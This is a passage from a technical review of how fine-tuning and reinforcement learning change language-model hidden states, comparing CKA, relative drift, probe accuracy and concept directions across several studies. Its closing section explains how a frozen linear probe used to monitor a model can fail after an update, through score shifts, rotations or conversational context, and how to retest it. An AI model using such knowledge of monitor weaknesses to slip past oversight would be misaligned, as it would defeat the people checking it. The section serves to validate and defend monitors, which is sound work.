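This doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the late layers' weights most, because a hidden state also contains everything that earlier layers have added. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, provides a clear example. One experiment trained only a memory table that a 48-layer model reads at its second layer, and kept all other weights fixed. Wu measured change by relative drift:

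relative drift = ‖new hidden states − old hidden states‖ / ‖old hidden states‖

On mathematics problems, the relative drift was zero at layer 1, 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48. The late layers' representations changed most, even though training hadn't updated those layers' weights.

CKA may also be less sensitive in the middle layers, where a single component accounts for nearly all the variance in some models. If this is true of the models in Li and colleagues' study, and fine-tuning doesn't change that component, CKA in the middle layers would stay near 1 however much the other components changed. Recomputing CKA without the first token of each text would show how much of the pattern this explains.

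### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues also estimated which connections between a model's components matter for each task. They ran the fine-tuned model on an input and on a corrupted copy that masked the important words, such as "tedious" in a film review. For each connection, they multiplied the change in activation between the two runs by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. The product estimates how much this preference would change if only that connection carried the corrupted activation.

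When only the 400 connections with the highest scores were kept and all others were set to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. In a second test, replacing the activations on these 400 connections with corrupted ones reduced performance by 79 to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44 to 67%, so the selected connections matter more, but the models are sensitive to this kind of disturbance in general.

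The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance, but don't report a correlation coefficient. They also compared importance with changes in attention rather than CKA, so the result doesn't directly show whether layers with a low CKA matter less.

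A layer could be essential to a task yet change very little during fine-tuning. If a pretrained model already detects sentiment in its fifth layer, for example, fine-tuning may only need to change later layers so that the model outputs "positive" or "negative".

Small changes to important components may still do harm. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at tasks of a different kind, and the decline tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more important components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the second task was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and tasks, by 2 to 84%. Training fewer weights might reduce the harm by itself, so freezing the same number of random components would be a useful control.

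### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

CKA measures how much a layer's representations change during fine-tuning, but not whether they already contained the information a task needs. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* combines CKA with a comparison designed to test this. It studies semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. The model receives a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and a linear output layer marks where the answer starts and ends.

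The study used four small models pretrained on Wikipedia articles and compared three conditions for each. Scores are F1 percentages, which here measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Parameter counts exclude the embeddings.

| Parameters | Untrained layers, kept fixed | Pretrained layers, kept fixed | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
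| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, pretraining accounts for 18.6 of the 39.7 points between the untrained and fully fine-tuned conditions, or 47%, compared with about 60% in the smallest model. Pretraining contributes more points in larger models, but the contribution of fine-tuning grows faster with model size.

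The middle column overstates what the pretrained layers provide alone, because the token embeddings were still trained in the first two conditions. The paper's stated reason for training them is that the model had never seen the marker between question and sentence used as a separator. Separate probes on the unmodified pretrained hidden states reached an F1 of 10 to 26%, but they were trained on only 500 examples, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

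During full fine-tuning, the early layers stayed close to the pretrained model, while CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. This agrees with the finding for BERT, though the change is much larger than in Li and colleagues' models. Small models with little pretraining might be expected to change more, but comparing the two sets of scores also requires a baseline from shuffled rows.

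The deeper layers therefore changed a lot while performance rose by up to 21 points, but this doesn't show that the models learned more about semantic roles. They may also have learned to find the exact boundaries of an answer. Refitting a probe for roles in a different format, before and after fine-tuning, would help distinguish these explanations.

### A low CKA without the largest drift

Wu's study of continual learning shows that CKA and relative drift can rank the same models differently. The study used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, not counting its memory table. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic, with 5,000 training examples for each.

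Besides the memory table, Wu tested two versions of LoRA, a method that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. In the shared version, Wu trained the same added matrices on all seven languages in turn. In the merged version, Wu trained new matrices for each language and added them permanently to the weights before starting the next.

The next table compares each final model with the original on 128 mathematics problems, using the last hidden state before the output matrix. The original model solved 55% of the problems.

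| Method | Relative drift | CKA | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 26% | 0.63 | 53% |
| Shared LoRA | 97% | 0.37 | 25% |
| Merged LoRA | 64% | 0.13 | 73% |

Merged LoRA had the lowest CKA, although its relative drift was a third smaller than shared LoRA's. On 64 programming problems, both measures showed more change in shared LoRA (39% drift, CKA of 0.90) than in merged LoRA (35% drift, CKA of 0.91).

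Wu attributes the disagreement to changes that CKA ignores but relative drift counts in full, such as rotations, uniform rescaling and a shift shared by all texts. Relative drift doesn't distinguish a change in the arrangement of the texts from a movement of the whole set.

The earlier four-input example can reproduce the disagreement. Suppose the hidden states are [3*a*, *b*, 10], where *a* is language and *b* is sentiment.

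| Change | Relative drift | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The third dimension rises from 10 to 20 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Language and sentiment make a quarter turn | 43% | 1.00 |
| A new pattern replaces language | 40% | 0.01 |

The last change has the smallest drift because most of each vector's length comes from the third dimension, which all inputs share. Centring removes that dimension, so CKA depends only on language and sentiment. Shared LoRA may have moved the representations of all mathematics problems in similar ways, while merged LoRA may have rearranged them more. Wu's figures don't establish this, but recomputing relative drift after centring and alignment would test it.

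Sample size and outliers may also have contributed to the low score. With 128 inputs and an effective dimension of 20, unrelated hidden states would have an average CKA of about 0.13, so the score for merged LoRA could be close to chance. With the memory table, the median drift on mathematics was 13%, but the hidden states for 5% of the problems moved by more than 58%. These outliers may explain why CKA fell to 0.63 on mathematics but stayed at 0.99 on code, where the drift was more even.

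Neither measure is a good guide to performance here. The model with the lowest CKA solved the most problems, and the one with the largest drift solved the fewest. Much of the difference in scores may come from the format of the answers. Wu's automatic checker found no final answer in 56 outputs from the original model, 96 from shared LoRA and 33 from merged LoRA, and counted them all as wrong.

These results come from one training seed and one order of languages, and the ranking by drift changed during the run. After five languages, merged LoRA had drifted by 76% and shared LoRA by 67%. A different language order or stopping point could therefore remove the disagreement.

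The choice of texts also matters for predicting forgetting. The memory table changed the hidden states for mathematics and code least, but its average loss on the languages it had already learned rose by 0.31, about as much as with shared LoRA (0.30) and more than with merged LoRA (0.16). Wu therefore measured how far the hidden states for each language's own prompts had moved since the model learned that language. The rank correlation between this drift and the increase in loss was 0.85 across 18 combinations of language and method, and 0.71 in a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B. The 18 cases aren't independent, because they come from only three training runs, but the results suggest measuring drift on texts that use the ability being tested for forgetting.

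### Does suppressed knowledge stay readable?

A model can stop producing something without losing the hidden states that represent it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers and an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a pair until there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible pairs, which acted as synonyms. No pair belonged to two symbols, so the tokens always determined which symbols had produced them.

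After pretraining on the whole grammar, the model trained on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. It had to stop writing the other three, but nothing in the new data contradicted their meaning.

At each checkpoint, Luo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to identify one of the hidden symbols, using only sequences with the remaining pairs. They then tested it on sequences in which that symbol appeared as a deleted pair. With 24 possible symbols, guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents a deleted pair the same way as its synonyms.

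The share of deleted pairs in the model's own output fell from one half to almost zero early in fine-tuning. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% and fell only after orders of magnitude more training. The measured similarity between the hidden states for synonyms changed after the same delay.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate. When the learning rate tripled, suppression took about a third as many steps, while the loss of readability took about a ninth as many. Luo and colleagues explain this by how their optimiser, Adam, moves the weights. The size of each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so *t* steps in the same direction move the weights a distance of about η*t*, while *t* steps in random directions move them only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and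 to 1/η² in the second. This suggests that the training objective causes suppression directly, while random movements of the weights slowly degrade the representation.

Two further tests support the explanation. In one, the training objective stopped penalising tokens once they were unlikely enough. The model stopped suppressing deleted pairs any further, but the probe's accuracy fell along the same curve as before. In the other, a weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the fall in accuracy, and a stronger one kept it close to 100% throughout. Neither strength changed how quickly the model stopped writing the deleted pairs.

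The probe's failure doesn't show that the information has gone, because the probe was fitted without deleted pairs, and one fitted on them might still have identified the symbol. However, the model's own predictions after contexts containing deleted pairs became worse at about the same time, so the model had also lost some ability to use those pairs.

Readable knowledge isn't always easy to restore either. Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the whole grammar, starting from various points in fine-tuning. The longer the model had been fine-tuned, the longer it took to start writing deleted pairs again, even while the probe was still almost perfect. Starting from points after suppression but before the loss of readability, the model relearned the three higher levels of the grammar faster than an untrained model learned them, but the lowest level more slowly. This test used a single seed.

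The slow loss may be rare in practice. Fine-tuning in the main experiment lasted up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining, whereas developers usually fine-tune for a small fraction of the pretraining time. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can make the loss happen sooner.

Some evidence suggests that the same delay occurs in natural language. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model on English and French, then trained it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its hidden states for coherent and shuffled French remained distinguishable until after step 100. This test compared hidden states by cosine similarity, without a probe. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to prefer one formatting style, a similar delay appeared only in some cases.

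### Does a concept direction survive reinforcement learning?

A concept may stay readable while its direction changes. Some methods assume the direction stays fixed. For example, before reinforcement learning, DiRL computes a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation, then uses it unchanged to guide the training.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average. The texts were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. Nabi computed the difference of means between the two sets of texts in each model and fitted logistic regression probes at all 28 layers.

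| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine between old and new differences of means | 0.45 |
| Lowest cosine, near layer 15 | 0.17 |
| Mean cosine between old and new probe weights | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the best probe before reinforcement learning | 99.75% |
| Accuracy of the best refitted probe afterwards | 99.5% |

The cosines were high in the earliest layers, where the hidden states had barely moved, and fell sharply in the middle layers. The texts were the same for every layer, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole change. Nabi describes the result as a change in the coordinates that express the distinction. But Nabi didn't align the two models first, so the cosines can't show whether the whole representation rotated or only this distinction moved. Nabi also didn't train the second model, so any other training that separates the two versions could have affected the result.

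The probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about reasoning itself. A classifier based only on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.991, so the probe may mostly distinguish mathematical vocabulary from other vocabulary. The probe was also refitted, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the old probe would do.

The old probe could still work in some layers, as in the earlier example of a direction that turned by 60 degrees. If the noise is the same in every direction and a refitted probe is 99.5% accurate, the old probe with a corrected threshold would be about 88% accurate at a cosine of 0.45, but only 67% accurate at 0.17. Real hidden states don't have equal noise in all directions, so finding the actual accuracy requires testing the old probe directly.

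Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, report much smaller changes from reinforcement learning. They represent a concept as a region around an axis, which is the average direction of the hidden states of texts that have the concept. The region is bounded by limits on the angle to the axis and on vector length. They fit the axis and limits separately at each checkpoint and measure how far the axis turns. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, most concepts' regions stayed nearly the same, while a few became more concentrated at particular layers. Pretraining CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changed concepts throughout the network.

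The two results may not conflict, because Tang and colleagues' axis includes the part that all hidden states share. Suppose this shared part has length 10, and a concept adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the concept's part turns by 90 degrees, the difference of means also turns by 90 degrees, but the cosine between Tang and colleagues' old and new axes is still 0.99.

Their validation results also suggest that many of the regions aren't specific to one concept. They tested equal numbers of texts with and without each concept and calculated the share of texts inside each region that had the concept. A share of 0.5 means the region doesn't separate the two groups. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average share was 0.79 for groups of related words, 0.61 for terms in mathematics problems and 0.57 for categories of meaning labelled by people. A stable axis is therefore weak evidence that a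 probe's direction has persisted through fine-tuning.

### Checking a probe after an update

Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model needs to know whether it still works after further training. For a text whose hidden state changes from *h* to *h′*, the frozen probe's score changes by exactly

w · (h′ − h)

Wu uses the same relation for next-token scores, because the output matrix stayed fixed in all three methods. The result depends on how far the state moves along *w*, which neither CKA nor total drift measures. A text's classification can't change if its state moves by less than its distance from the probe's boundary, |*w · h + b*| / ‖*w*‖. A longer move may also have no effect if it is at right angles to *w*.

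A frozen probe should therefore be tested on labelled texts even when CKA is high. A shift that leaves CKA at 1 can still make a monitor unusable. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average for harmless texts, so that 1% of harmless texts trigger it. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless texts will trigger it. The AUROC would not change, so the test should also measure false alarms and missed cases at the threshold in use.

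The number of test texts a researcher needs depends on what the monitor must detect. With 200 labelled texts and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Checking a false-alarm rate of 1% requires thousands of harmless texts, because only about two in 200 would trigger an alarm.

Labels made before fine-tuning remain valid if they describe the text, such as whether a review is favourable. If they describe the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer is false, the researcher has to collect and label new answers, because the fine-tuned model may respond differently to the same prompt.

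Failure doesn't always mean that the monitor needs a completely new probe. A researcher can try simple corrections in order, fitting each on one set of texts and testing it on another:

1. Reset the threshold, which corrects a shift in the scores.
2. Rescale each dimension to its old mean and variance, which corrects changes of scale.
3. Rotate the new hidden states onto the old ones with the Procrustes method, which corrects a rotation of the whole representation.
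4. Refit the probe, which also works if the concept has moved relative to everything else.

The first correction that restores accuracy suggests what kind of change caused the failure. If even a refitted probe does badly, that layer no longer suits a linear monitor of the concept, though another layer may. The test texts should also include the kinds of conversation in which the monitor will run, because a probe can work on isolated questions but its predictions can reverse in a conversation, as happened with the factuality probe for Gemma 3.
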